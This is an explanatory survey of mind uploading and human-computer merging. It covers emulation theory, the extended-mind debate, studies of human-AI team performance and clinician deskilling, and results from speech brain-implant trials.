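# Mind uploading and the range between a person at a terminal and a fully digital mind

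## The range of configurations and the terms used to describe it

Mind uploading means creating a mind that runs on a computer and is derived from a particular human brain. Nobody has done it. Writers on the subject call the result an upload. The broader term "digital person" covers anyone whose mind runs entirely on a computer, whether or not it began as a copy of a biological human. At the other end of the range is a person typing at a screen, whose brain interacts with the computer only through fingers and eyes.

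Several arrangements lie between a person at a terminal and a fully digital mind. A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both. An ambitious version would connect a person to an AI through a very high-capacity link, which is one of the things Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, means by a "merge". Gradual replacement would swap parts of the brain for artificial ones, step by step, while the person stays awake and functioning. Scan-and-copy would record a brain's structure, usually destroying the brain in the process, and run a model of it on a computer. Another route is to build a chatbot from someone's letters and recordings, without scanning or altering the brain.

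### Four quantities instead of one line

The configurations in this range vary in four quantities that do not rise together, so a single line from more human to more machine describes them poorly. Bandwidth is the rate at which information passes between brain and machine. Delegation is the share of a task's thinking that the machine does. Substitution is the share of the person's own mental processes that run on artificial hardware. Copyability is the extent to which anyone can copy, pause, back up or speed up the mind.

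A lawyer might hand nearly all her work to an AI that reads the files, drafts the contracts and answers the clients, while she glances at the result and presses send. Her delegation is close to total, but her substitution is zero because all her own thinking still takes place in neurons. If the service went down, she would lose an assistant but no part of her mind. Her bandwidth is that of a keyboard, and using the AI does not make her any more copyable.

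In a few laboratory rats, by contrast, a machine has taken over a small part of the animal's own neural processing, without any delegation in the lawyer's sense. *A Framework for Approaches to Transfer of a Mind's Substrate* (Bamford, 2012) describes two such experiments from 2011. In one, Berger and colleagues chemically blocked the path between two areas of a rat's hippocampus, a structure involved in forming memories. Their device recorded neurons upstream of the block, computed in real time what the healthy connection would have passed on, and delivered the result downstream as electrical stimulation, and the rat could do its memory task. In the other, on which Bamford himself worked, Prueckl and colleagues bypassed a small circuit of the cerebellum in an anaesthetised rat, and the artificial circuit learned a precisely timed reflex that the drugged brain could not have learned. Both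 substitutes worked only within a narrow experimental setting, both teams had picked brain areas with unusually clear one-way wiring, and Bamford saw no obvious way to move an individual's existing memories into an artificial part.

Bandwidth is the quantity that fits the line worst, because the need for it is greatest in the middle. A person at a screen needs little, and an upload has no living brain left to link to, but a half-replaced brain would need an enormous amount. Connections inside the brain far outnumber those at its edges, so, as Bamford observes, the number of joins between living and artificial tissue would peak partway through a gradual replacement. Inserting electrodes also damages tissue, and he expected that inserting enough to sample most brain areas even sparsely would do substantial harm.

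The boundary between delegation and substitution is less firm than the lawyer's case suggests. Suppose her software were connected to her brain for decades and came to hold most of her memories and plans. Some people think that the combined person, made up of brain and software, could eventually do without the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, did not count this as brain emulation, which means running a faithful working model of a brain. They called it a transition to a posthuman state and thought its feasibility ill-defined. Whether delegation can ever become substitution depends on which processes count as the person's own, which can't be determined by listing the hardware.

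Rough values for the main cases look like this:

| Configuration | Bandwidth | Delegation | Substitution | Copyability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person at a screen | Limited by hands, voice and senses | None to nearly all | None | None |
| Person with a brain implant | Limited by the implant | None to nearly all | None, or one small function | None |
| Person joined to an AI by a high-capacity link | High | Probably high | Disputed | The AI only |
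| Brain halfway through gradual replacement | Very high | None needed | About half | The artificial half at most |
| Scanned human brain run on a computer | No living brain to link | None needed | All, if the mind is still that person's | Full |
| Chatbot built from a person's records | No link to the brain | None to nearly all | None | Full |

### Routes to an artificial substrate

Only some of these configurations would move a mind off its biological substrate, the physical material it runs on. Bamford, a neural engineer, sorted the proposals for doing so along two axes. An online route runs the biological and artificial systems side by side for a time, both carrying the same individual. An offline route gathers data about the person first and builds from it later, perhaps long after the person's death. Bottom-up routes start from small parts such as neurons and synapses and rely on their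 combination to produce a person. Top-down routes start from the whole person's behaviour and work back to the internal settings that would produce it.

| | Bottom-up | Top-down |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Reconstruction from a brain scan | Reconstruction from records of behaviour |
| Online | Gradual replacement of brain parts | Close coupling of a person and a robot |

Bamford found no serious proposals for the online, top-down cell, so he filled it with a thought experiment about a robot with a human body plan and a brain-like control system that starts out in a childlike state. If the robot only lived alongside someone, it would pick up some of their habits and become a helper or a friend. Bamford suggests two ways to bind the pair more closely. Engineers could couple their reward systems, so that whatever pleased one pleased the other. They could also make the two bodies overlap, with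 the robot either worn as an exoskeleton or implanted as a control system wired to the person's own senses and muscles. The two controllers would then share one point of view and have to make the same movements, and they might learn to identify as a single individual. Bamford doesn't claim that this is feasible or desirable, and he leaves open how the two would share control and how the transfer would finish. Still, a person wired for years to an AI that shared her senses would be somewhere near this cell, so it is less exotic than it looked in 2012.

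With an online route, it is hard to name the moment at which the person stopped being biological, or died, and Bamford expects this to make it easier for people to accept the result as the same individual. Offline routes have a practical advantage for people alive now, who could store a brain or a set of records and leave most of the technology to later generations. A bottom-up builder may miss a detail that mattered, or may find that good parts do not add up to working behaviour. A top-down builder may find that a great many inner settings match the records equally well or, because human behaviour changes over the years, that none match them all.

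### Simulation and emulation

A model fitted to behaviour and a model built from brain tissue could give the same answers for different reasons. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a system's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs.

Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definitions of simulation and emulation start with a system that has an internal state x(t) at time t. One rule, f, takes that state and the current input I and yields the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). A second rule, g, turns the state into output, O(t) = g(x(t)). Another system, with its own state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if, in addition, F is the same rule as f once the states of the two systems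 have been matched one-to-one. A model of a brain would probably fail even the condition for simulation, because brain dynamics are plausibly chaotic, so tiny differences at the start would grow until the model and the original diverged. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model would then behave in a way that the original could have behaved.

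*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same distinction and requires an emulation to match the internal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven candidate levels, from broad information-processing modules through networks of spiking neurons down to quantum interactions. Their project depends on what they call scale separation, the assumption that at some level, the finer detail below no longer affects what happens above, much as a program's logic does not depend on the exact currents in the chip. They accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such level.

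Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can convincingly reproduce the diarist's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Better training on the same pages would not close this gap, because the diary holds far too little information to specify the brain that wrote it.

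Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish whether a model counts as an emulation from how faithful it is. They define a "minimal brain emulation" by requirements on such things as the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types and the capacity of connections to change, and they measure faithfulness by how well the model's predictions match the living brain. They also define "whole brain", which other researchers use loosely, as 90% or more of the neurons in the original. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so a model could leave out more than eight billion of them and still meet that threshold. This matters little for now, because meaningful progress is still confined to small animals.

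### Whether it is conscious and whether it is the same person

Functionalism is the view most favourable to uploading on the question of whether an accurate emulation of a human brain would have a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines it as the view that a mental state depends on the role it plays in a system, not on what the system is made of. In a deliberately crude version, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for relief, anxiety and, unless a stronger desire prevents it, wincing or moaning. In humans, some kind of nerve activity plays this role. On this view, if a state of a silicon machine played the same role, the machine would be in pain too.

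This view is more demanding than judging by behaviour. A skilled actor can wince on cue without feeling pain, and a functionalist can explain this by saying that the actor lacks the inner state with the right relations to injury, belief and desire. The difference between simulation and emulation matters for the same reason. A functionalist can infer little from matching outputs alone, but an emulation also copies the inner organisation, provided that its builders chose the right level of detail.

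Biological theorists of consciousness hold that no nonbiological system can be conscious, however well it works. The philosopher David Chalmers leans towards functionalism, but he grants in *Mind Uploading* (2014) that there is nothing close to an orthodox theory of which systems can be conscious.

He splits the question "Will I survive?" into two questions, "Will the upload be conscious?" and "Will it be me?" A twin who matched you molecule for molecule would have the same organisation as you and, if functionalism is right, the same kind of experiences. But the twin would be somebody else, and if a murderer killed you and spared the twin, you would be dead. A functionalist can therefore be confident that an upload would be conscious without knowing whether it would be the person who was scanned. Functionalism about consciousness does not solve the problem of personal identity, which is the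 problem of what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another.

Sandberg and Bostrom's success criteria for emulation separate performance, consciousness and personal identity. One kind of emulation can fill a person's social role, doing their job and, in the extreme case, passing for them among acquaintances. Another has the kind of experiences the original brain would have had. A third continues the original person, so that it would be rational for that person to care about the emulation's future as their own. Sandberg and Bostrom set these three aside and work on the lower levels of their list, and Zanichelli and colleagues likewise exclude consciousness and the preservation of personality. The engineering literature mostly does not address the questions that would matter most to someone considering being uploaded.

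Asking an upload whether the original person survived would not help much. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival, quotes one respondent who pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone keen on surviving this way would still be keen, "by definition of faithful emulation". The upload would therefore claim that the person had survived whether or not this was true.

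Bamford sets consciousness aside, argues that identity has no objective reality, and asks instead what would lead the upload, the original, their friends and society to believe that the two are one person. This makes the problem easier to study, but someone deciding whether to let a laboratory destroy their brain will probably want to know more than whether people will believe the upload is them.

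### Four reasons for wanting such futures

People who hope for such futures give four main reasons. First, a closer link with computers might let humans keep taking part in decisions when AI outperforms them. FXStreet (2023) reported that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, favours brain-computer interfaces because they would preserve "meaningful agency". Second, uploading might let a person escape death, and Sandberg and Bostrom write of back-up copies and "digital immortality". Third, machines whose architecture mirrors the human brain might carry human values forward. Zanichelli and colleagues list this hope among the motives for emulation research. Fourth, minds on computers might have better lives than bodies allow, since emulation could be what Sandberg and Bostrom call "a radical new form of human enhancement".

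## A person using a computer through a screen

Hundreds of millions of people already leave some of their thinking to a computer. Since before the current AI systems existed, people have argued about whether this makes users partners with the computer, extends their minds, or only gives them a good tool.

### Partnership as a temporary stage

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider made the founding proposal in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), which borrowed its central term from biology. A certain insect pollinates the fig tree and its larva feeds inside the tree's ovary, so neither species can do without the other. Licklider hoped that people and computers would come to depend on each other as closely, and he contrasted this with two existing arrangements. In older machinery, the operator supplied all the direction and the machine extended the operator's arm or eye. In the big automated systems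 of the 1950s, the operators mostly did the tasks that engineers had failed to automate.

Licklider's evidence that a partnership with a computer would help came from observing his own work. He had found no study of how scientists or engineers spent their working hours, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record how he spent his. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs, and teaching an assistant to plot them. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech through noise, but each had measured the noise differently. He spent several hours converting the figures, then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He was also embarrassed to find that he chose which problems to attempt largely by whether he could manage the clerical work. He admitted that a sample of one person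 observing himself was inadequate.

Licklider's proposed division of labour follows from that record. People would set the goals, think of hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle the rare situations that no programmer had foreseen. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and draw the graphs. It could also suggest diagnoses and spot patterns, but only in a secondary role. All this had to happen at the speed of conversation. Licklider gave the example of a commander who formulates his problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer and gets twenty feet of printed numbers the following week, after the battle has been lost.

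Much of the paper lists equipment that did not exist yet. Licklider wanted computers that many users could share, a surface that person and machine could both write on, and recognition of about 2,000 spoken words. He also wanted a way to give a computer a goal instead of a list of steps, and he thought the gap between human and computer languages might be the most serious obstacle. A present-day AI assistant easily meets these requirements and goes beyond the role he gave computers, since it will propose hypotheses and criticise results as readily as it plots graphs.

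Licklider half expected this. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and he wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". An Air Force study group had guessed that machines might do militarily significant thinking by themselves from 1980. On that schedule, he allowed five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, adding that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He expected this period to be temporary but the most creative in history.

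Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that superhuman intelligence could arrive through better links between people and computers, which he called intelligence amplification. He thought this was very likely a much easier route to it than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. Someone who starts with a person doesn't first have to work out what a mind is. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. The projects he wanted included chess tournaments open to human-computer teams, and decision software that took guidance from its user as well as giving answers.

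This is a good argument about where to start, but a weaker one about the long-term outcome. A person with a computer began far ahead of a computer alone, but only the computer improves much each year, so the advantage of adding a person shrinks with each new model.

Vinge had also hoped that amplification would be the safer approach, but he ended up unconvinced. He thought amplified individuals might form a "rather sinister elite", and that humans have an evolved tendency to treat competition as deadly, which a mind built from scratch might lack. The only advantage he still saw in amplification was that it might offer more options.

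### Whether the machine can be part of the mind

Licklider and Vinge both assumed that the person and the computer were two separate things working together. On that view, the lawyer who delegates nearly everything to an AI still has her whole mind in her head. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers think that anyone who draws the mind's boundary there needs to argue for it.

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, begin with the computer game Tetris, in which a player fits falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape through 90 degrees in the imagination takes about a second. Turning it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time needed to choose the button, and players often press it to find out whether the shape will fit. They then imagine a player with an implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's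 work as part of the player's thinking. The button does the same job, so Clark and Chalmers ask what reason there is to treat it differently, other than its location outside the skull. Their general rule, which later writers call the parity principle, is that a process that would count as part of thinking if it happened in the head counts as part of thinking wherever it happens.

Clark and Chalmers extend their argument from cognitive processing to belief with the story of Otto and Inga. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because the address was in her memory.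 The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that he also had the belief before he looked. If a twin with an identical body and brain had written down 51st Street by mistake, he would walk to 51st Street, and he and Otto would have different beliefs only because their notebooks differed.

This is functionalism carried past the skin, with a page in the role that neurons usually play. Not every notebook qualifies, however. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case:

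1. He has the notebook constantly, and rarely acts without consulting it where it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted it at some earlier time, which is why it is there.

They call the fourth feature arguable because people may pick up beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. They think the internet would probably fail several of these tests for most people.

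Clark and Chalmers's argument allows the notebook to be part of Otto's mind even if his connection to it is slow. They imagine Lucy, whose own memory has only a poor link to the rest of her brain, and say that she still believes what she can retrieve. If they are right, a person could extend her mind through a keyboard, without waiting for an implant. They place belief and unconscious thinking partly outside the brain, but say that experiences may well depend on the brain alone. A notebook that holds part of Otto's mind would not help him if his brain died. A footnote says that the paper lists its authors in order of how strongly they believe its thesis, with Clark first.

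Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke that the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to infer that an object is part of a thinker because it interacts closely with the thinker. Nerves, for example, interact closely with the muscles they drive but are not part of them. Adams and Aizawa argue that a process is cognitive because of its own nature, and they propose two tests. First, it must involve content that does not get its meaning from convention. Thoughts, on their view, have such content, but written words do not, because they mean something only when people have agreed on a language. Second, it must run on the kinds of mechanism that psychologists have found in the brain, with their characteristic laws of memory and perception. They grant that things outside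 the head could pass in principle but maintain that none do.

Clark replied that the pencil joke rests on the wrong question. In a passage that appears in the blog post *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010), he calls it almost unintelligible to ask whether a neuron or a pencil is "cognitive" by itself. No single neuron thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either, so an object's inability to think this by itself doesn't show that it isn't part of a thinker.

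Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, criticises the two tests. Adams and Aizawa allow that not every part of a cognitive process needs unborrowed meaning. Otto's brain supplies plenty of it, so Otto and his notebook together pass that test. The test of mechanism would rule out an animal whose memory worked by different laws from a human's, which seems too strict. Piredda accepts that the argument moves from close coupling to being part of a thinking system, but denies that this is a fallacy. She says researchers should use close coupling to decide where a thinking system ends, given some minimal idea of what thinking is.

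Piredda's first point seems right, but one of Adams and Aizawa's arguments is now weaker. They argued that brains differ from personal computers and phones because brains can process language, recognise faces under varying conditions and drive cars, while those devices can't. Machines can now do all three, so Adams and Aizawa can no longer cite these tasks as things machines fail to do, though they could still reply that machines do them by other means.

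Coupling can join two minds as easily as a mind and an object, and this is a bigger difficulty for an AI than for a notebook. Clark and Chalmers accept it, and suggest that a person's beliefs might be held partly by a spouse, a secretary or an accountant. An AI that reads the files and decides what to argue is more like the secretary than Otto's notebook, and few employers would claim a secretary's reasoning as their own. In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams and Maher defend the extended mind against the charge of fallacy, but add that the whole system must take responsibility for what it means. That condition could separate the cases. When a contract turns out to be wrong, the lawyer answers for it, and it is hard to see how she and the software could take responsibility as a single system.

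### Otto's conditions and an AI assistant

An assistant on a phone meets the first two conditions for a heavy user, because she has it with her all day and asking takes seconds. The last two depend on what she asks for. If the assistant stores what she has told it (her appointments, her notes, the name of a client's daughter), it works much like Otto's notebook, and she did once accept each item. If it composes a new answer, she has never seen the content before, so she can't have already accepted it. *Reclaim your extended mind*, a personal blog post by a regular user of AI tools, applies the same conditions and concludes that the first three are met but not the fourth, since nobody checks everything these systems produce.

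The third condition may be the more awkward one, because it requires the user to accept answers without scrutiny, the way people accept their own memories. That is unwise with an AI system, which can invent a plausible detail when it lacks the real one. But the more carefully the user checks its answers, the less the system counts as part of her mind by Clark and Chalmers's standard, and the more it resembles a colleague.

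The problem is worse when someone else owns the assistant. Clark and Chalmers ask, without settling it, whether Otto would believe whatever another person had written in his notebook. A company that updates an assistant may change the answers millions of users get overnight. If the assistant were part of those users' minds, updating it would be more like interfering with a person than servicing a product. Clark and Chalmers draw this implication for a person's surroundings in general.

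Clark is fairly relaxed about this. Downes (2025) quotes him predicting that people will "get used to" extending their minds with more personalised AI. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argued that building hybrid thinking systems is basic human nature. But New Scientist reports that he worries about dependence, because people who extend themselves into online services become vulnerable if those services go down. Others think the old categories fit badly. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) coins a word for cases between a person's intention and an extension of her mind, such as writing or drawing with software that generates part of the work. It counts "creative atrophy" among the risks.

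Researchers can study the work a person does with a computer without settling whose mind is doing it. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* contrasts the extended mind with distributed cognition, an older, related approach that examines how people and their tools share a task. For anyone who hopes that humans will stay useful beside stronger machines, the practical question is whether the two together do better work than either could alone.

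### Whether the pair beats its parts

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 measured effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The combination usually did better than people alone, but on average it did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses came in tasks that involved choosing between options. Tasks that involved creating something went significantly better, though few of the experiments had tested any. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

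A simple example explains the last result. Suppose an AI reads 100 scans and gets 90 right, and a doctor overrules it twelve times. She corrects an error in five of those cases and replaces a right answer with a wrong one in the other seven, so the pair gets 88 right, two fewer than the AI alone. This can happen even if she is very good at reading scans, because the result depends on whether her corrections outnumber her mistakes when she disagrees with the AI. Now suppose a better model gets 98 right. Even if she corrects both of its errors, three mistaken interventions leave the pair worse off than the AI alone.

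Most of the systems in those experiments were far weaker than today's, so the average is out of date. But the mechanism gives no reason to expect better results from stronger models in the same kind of task, because each improvement leaves less for the person to correct.

Information can also be lost in the conversation between a person and a computer, even when the computer has the relevant knowledge. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the British public short medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever sources they would normally use. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Users left out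 symptoms that the model needed and did not always adopt its correct suggestions. The participants were laypeople, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used, so the gap may not stay this large.

Chess has the longest record of any field here. In 1998, a year after losing to the computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer, much as Vinge had proposed. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, against a field that included grandmasters with computers. For some years people cited this as proof that a person with a computer would beat a computer alone. But chess programs kept improving, and a player who overrules one of the best now usually makes the move worse. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days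 to think, most games in the top events now end in draws. Good play by both sides may simply lead to a draw, so people could still be contributing something that the results don't show, but it would have to be small.

Chess is also about as unfavourable to Licklider's human partner as a task could be, because the rules fix the goal and nobody has to decide what counts as winning. A lawyer's client may not know what he wants from a settlement until he has talked it through, and he still has to choose, even with a better program. People therefore keep a part in the work because they must decide what outcome they want, even where the machine is better at getting it. This is a different reason from the one Vinge had in mind.

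### Loss of skill

Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for using outside aids to reduce mental work. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) give calculators, satellite navigation and the internet as examples, and note that people usually welcome the saved effort but worry about how offloading affects them. New Scientist describes a 2018 study of museum visitors who photographed the exhibits and, in effect, relied on their phones to remember them. The magazine also quotes Clark as saying that "offloading begets offloading", because people who use an ability less have more reason to offload it next time.

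The most direct evidence on AI comes from doctors. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. They looked only at examinations done without the software, comparing the three months before it arrived with the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

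That is a large fall for experienced doctors in so short a time, but the study can't establish that the software caused it, because it compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used AI. The patients and the doctors' workload may have differed between the periods in ways that the researchers did not measure. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect would grow, level off or disappear once doctors noticed it.

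If the effect is real, it complicates the comparison between an AI and a part of the mind. Clark and Chalmers point out that removing the outside half of a coupled system lowers performance, just as removing part of the brain would. But the Polish doctors appear to have ended up worse than they were before they had the AI, whereas losing an ordinary tool should only put its user back where she started. The lawyer whose service goes down may likewise be worse at drafting contracts than she was before she had it.

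How people use the machine probably matters a lot. Clark's 2025 paper cites research on the board game Go, in which human players' moves became more novel after programs had surpassed them. Those players could learn from the programs but made their own moves in competition. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, make a similar distinction between active and passive students, and think that generative AI is likely to reduce students' mental activity by substituting for it. Licklider gave people the job of judging the machine's work, which takes much the same knowledge as doing it. For example, a doctor who has stopped noticing small growths is poorly placed to tell when the software has missed one.

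## A person with a brain implant

Most recent progress in brain-computer interfaces has come from implants that only read from the brain. These implants have let people with paralysis write, talk and keep working. Some people who fund and build implants also want a link fast enough for healthy people to keep pace with AI.

### From neural activity to words

Neurons signal with spikes, which are electrical pulses about a thousandth of a second long. An electrode close enough to a neuron picks up its spikes, often mixed with those of a few neighbours. Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024), in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, describe an implant for a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Strangers could no longer understand his speech. Surgeons placed four grids of 64 electrodes each, 1.5 millimetres deep, in the part of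 the cortex that drives the muscles of speech. That makes 256 recording points in a brain of about 86 billion neurons. The system then works in five steps:

1. The man tries to say a sentence. His mouth can't form it properly, but his motor cortex still produces the commands.
2. Cables through the skull carry the signals to computers on a cart, which extract the neural activity at each electrode.
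3. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which phoneme he is attempting. Phonemes are the basic sounds of a language, such as the "p" in "pat".
4. A language model turns the string of phonemes into words from a vocabulary of 125,000, and two further models pick the likeliest sentence.
5. The words appear on a screen, and a program reads them out in a voice resembling the one he had before he fell ill.

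The neural network is the decoder, and it learns from examples. The man tries to say sentences shown on a screen, so the researchers know which sounds should go with which brain activity. The network decodes his attempts to move his mouth, which is far from reading his thoughts. It tends to confuse sounds that the mouth makes in similar ways, but the language models correct many of these errors. For example, if he tries to say "I went to work by bus" and the decoder mistakes the "b" in "bus" for a "p", the rest of the sentence usually makes the right word clear.

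An implant for movement works in much the same way, but its decoder produces a direction and a speed. *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click* reports that the same man steered a cursor after 40 seconds of calibration, even though his electrodes were in an area that controls speech.

### Speed and accuracy in trials

In 2023, speech implants were fast but got about one word in four wrong, enough to make a listener misunderstand many sentences. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* reported 62 words a minute from one participant with ALS, with errors in 23.8% of words when the vocabulary was large. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review, reports 78 words a minute for another participant, with errors in 25% of words.

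The 2024 implant was slower but far more accurate. After half an hour of training sentences, it decoded a 50-word vocabulary with almost no mistakes. On the second day, after another 1.4 hours of training, it decoded a 125,000-word vocabulary with a 9.8% error rate. The error rate later settled at 2.5%, and the man communicated at 31.6 words a minute, compared with about six using a head-controlled mouse. During the first test he cried with joy, and the researchers paused the test so that he and his family could celebrate.

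Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) report in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech* that he has since used the implant at home for most of two years. His carers connect the equipment in about 20 minutes, and no researcher needs to be present. He used it for more than 3,800 hours, produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job. The study's average of 9.5 hours a day is close to his own earlier estimate of 70 hours a week, given in Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts in a Man*.

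The study also reports an accuracy of more than 99%, but he reached it at about 31 words a minute, not 56, by repeating prompts and trying to voice them. When he mouthed the prompts silently, which he found less tiring, he managed about 50 words a minute with 3.5% errors. In everyday use, he rated 53.3% of sentences as right at once, corrected another 12.9%, and marked 26.1% as mostly correct. The rest, about one sentence in thirteen, failed. All these figures come from one very committed man, and nobody knows yet how typical he is.

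Other groups are working on typing and imagined speech. An implant that lets people type on a virtual keyboard reached 22 words a minute, according to Live in the Future's *110 Characters Per Minute, 1.6% Errors*, a secondary source. Kunz and colleagues showed in 2025 that a decoder can pick up some imagined speech, though with many more errors than when people try to speak. They also tested a safeguard that kept the decoder off until the user imagined a particular phrase.

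Neuralink, Musk's implant company, has more participants than these trials but has published less about them. Its robot inserts flexible threads with electrodes into the brain, and the threads connect to a unit in the skull. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* the company's announcement in late 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved LINK, a pivotal trial that may be open to people with ALS. A pivotal trial is a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. The agency has not approved the implant for sale. Neuralink says it has had "30+ participants" so far, but it did not say how many people the new trial would include or how long it would run.

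The first recipient was Noland Arbaugh, the subject of Vance's *The Merge*. Some weeks after his operation in 2024, several threads pulled back out of his brain tissue, and he controlled the cursor more slowly. According to Neuralink, its engineers changed the software, and he soon beat his earlier speed with fewer working electrodes. At least at that stage, the number of electrodes was not limiting his speed.

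### Writing into the brain

Mistakes are less of a problem when an implant reads from the brain than when it writes to it. A decoder needs only a reliable connection between the recorded activity and the intended word, and the user can correct its mistakes afterwards. To write, engineers have to produce the right pattern in the right neurons, but a pulse of current excites many of the neurons around an electrode, including some that should stay silent. Speech implants only record brain activity. Deep brain stimulation, which doctors use to treat the tremor of Parkinson's disease, does send current into the brain, but in steady pulses that carry no message.

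The best-known attempt to write a meaningful pattern grew out of the rat hippocampus experiments. In 2018, Hampson, Berger and colleagues tested a memory prosthesis in people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in the hippocampus so that doctors could find where their seizures began. Each person saw a picture, waited, and then had to pick it out from several others. The researchers recorded from two connected areas of the hippocampus, CA3 and CA1. For each person, they fitted a model that predicted CA1 firing from CA3 firing when the person remembered a picture correctly. On later trials, they stimulated CA1 with the predicted pattern while the person was looking at the picture. Performance improved by 37% on this task and by 35% on a later recognition test.

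These are large effects, but the stimulation only helped people store a picture already in front of them, using a pattern from their own brains. It did not give anyone a memory of something they had never seen. In 2024, the team tried fixed patterns for whole categories of picture, such as animals, in 14 people. Memory changed significantly in about a fifth of the combinations of person and category, and in roughly a third of those it got worse.

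Writing a skill into the brain would be even harder. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, gives the example of copying a pianist's cortical activity into someone else. The pattern would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles, senses and way of correcting errors, because playing depends on how these work together. Jiang thinks stimulation may speed up learning but doubts it could replace practice, and leaves open whether purely factual knowledge could be written in.

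### Ultrasound instead of electrodes

Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded in pursuit of his "merge", wants to avoid putting electrodes into brain tissue. It launched publicly in January 2026 with about $250 million, part of it from OpenAI. The company says brain-computer interfaces need several orders of magnitude more bandwidth. It plans to do this by using molecules to connect with neurons and ultrasound to carry information in and out.

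Some of this has experimental support. Ultrasound can measure the small changes in blood flow that follow neural activity. Researchers at Caltech, including some who later co-founded Merge, used these measurements to predict which way a monkey would move. In 2024, a related team recorded brain activity from a man after surgeons had replaced part of his skull with a plate that lets ultrasound through. An ordinary skull weakens and distorts the sound. Blood flow also takes a second or more to respond, by which time a fluent speaker has produced about ten phonemes.

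Molecules that respond directly to neural activity might remove this delay. Mikhail Shapiro, another co-founder, has developed gas-filled protein shells that show up on ultrasound, and his laboratory has tested them in cells and animals. Getting something similar into human neurons would probably take gene therapy. Merge's high-bandwidth interface is still only a plan. When the company launched, it had shown no working device and no results of its own in people.

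### Ten bits a second

Merge and Neuralink both assume that a higher-bandwidth connection would help even people who can already speak and type. Musk has said of communicating with AI: "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow." Zheng and Meister (2024) quote him in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* and argue that fingers are not what makes communication slow.

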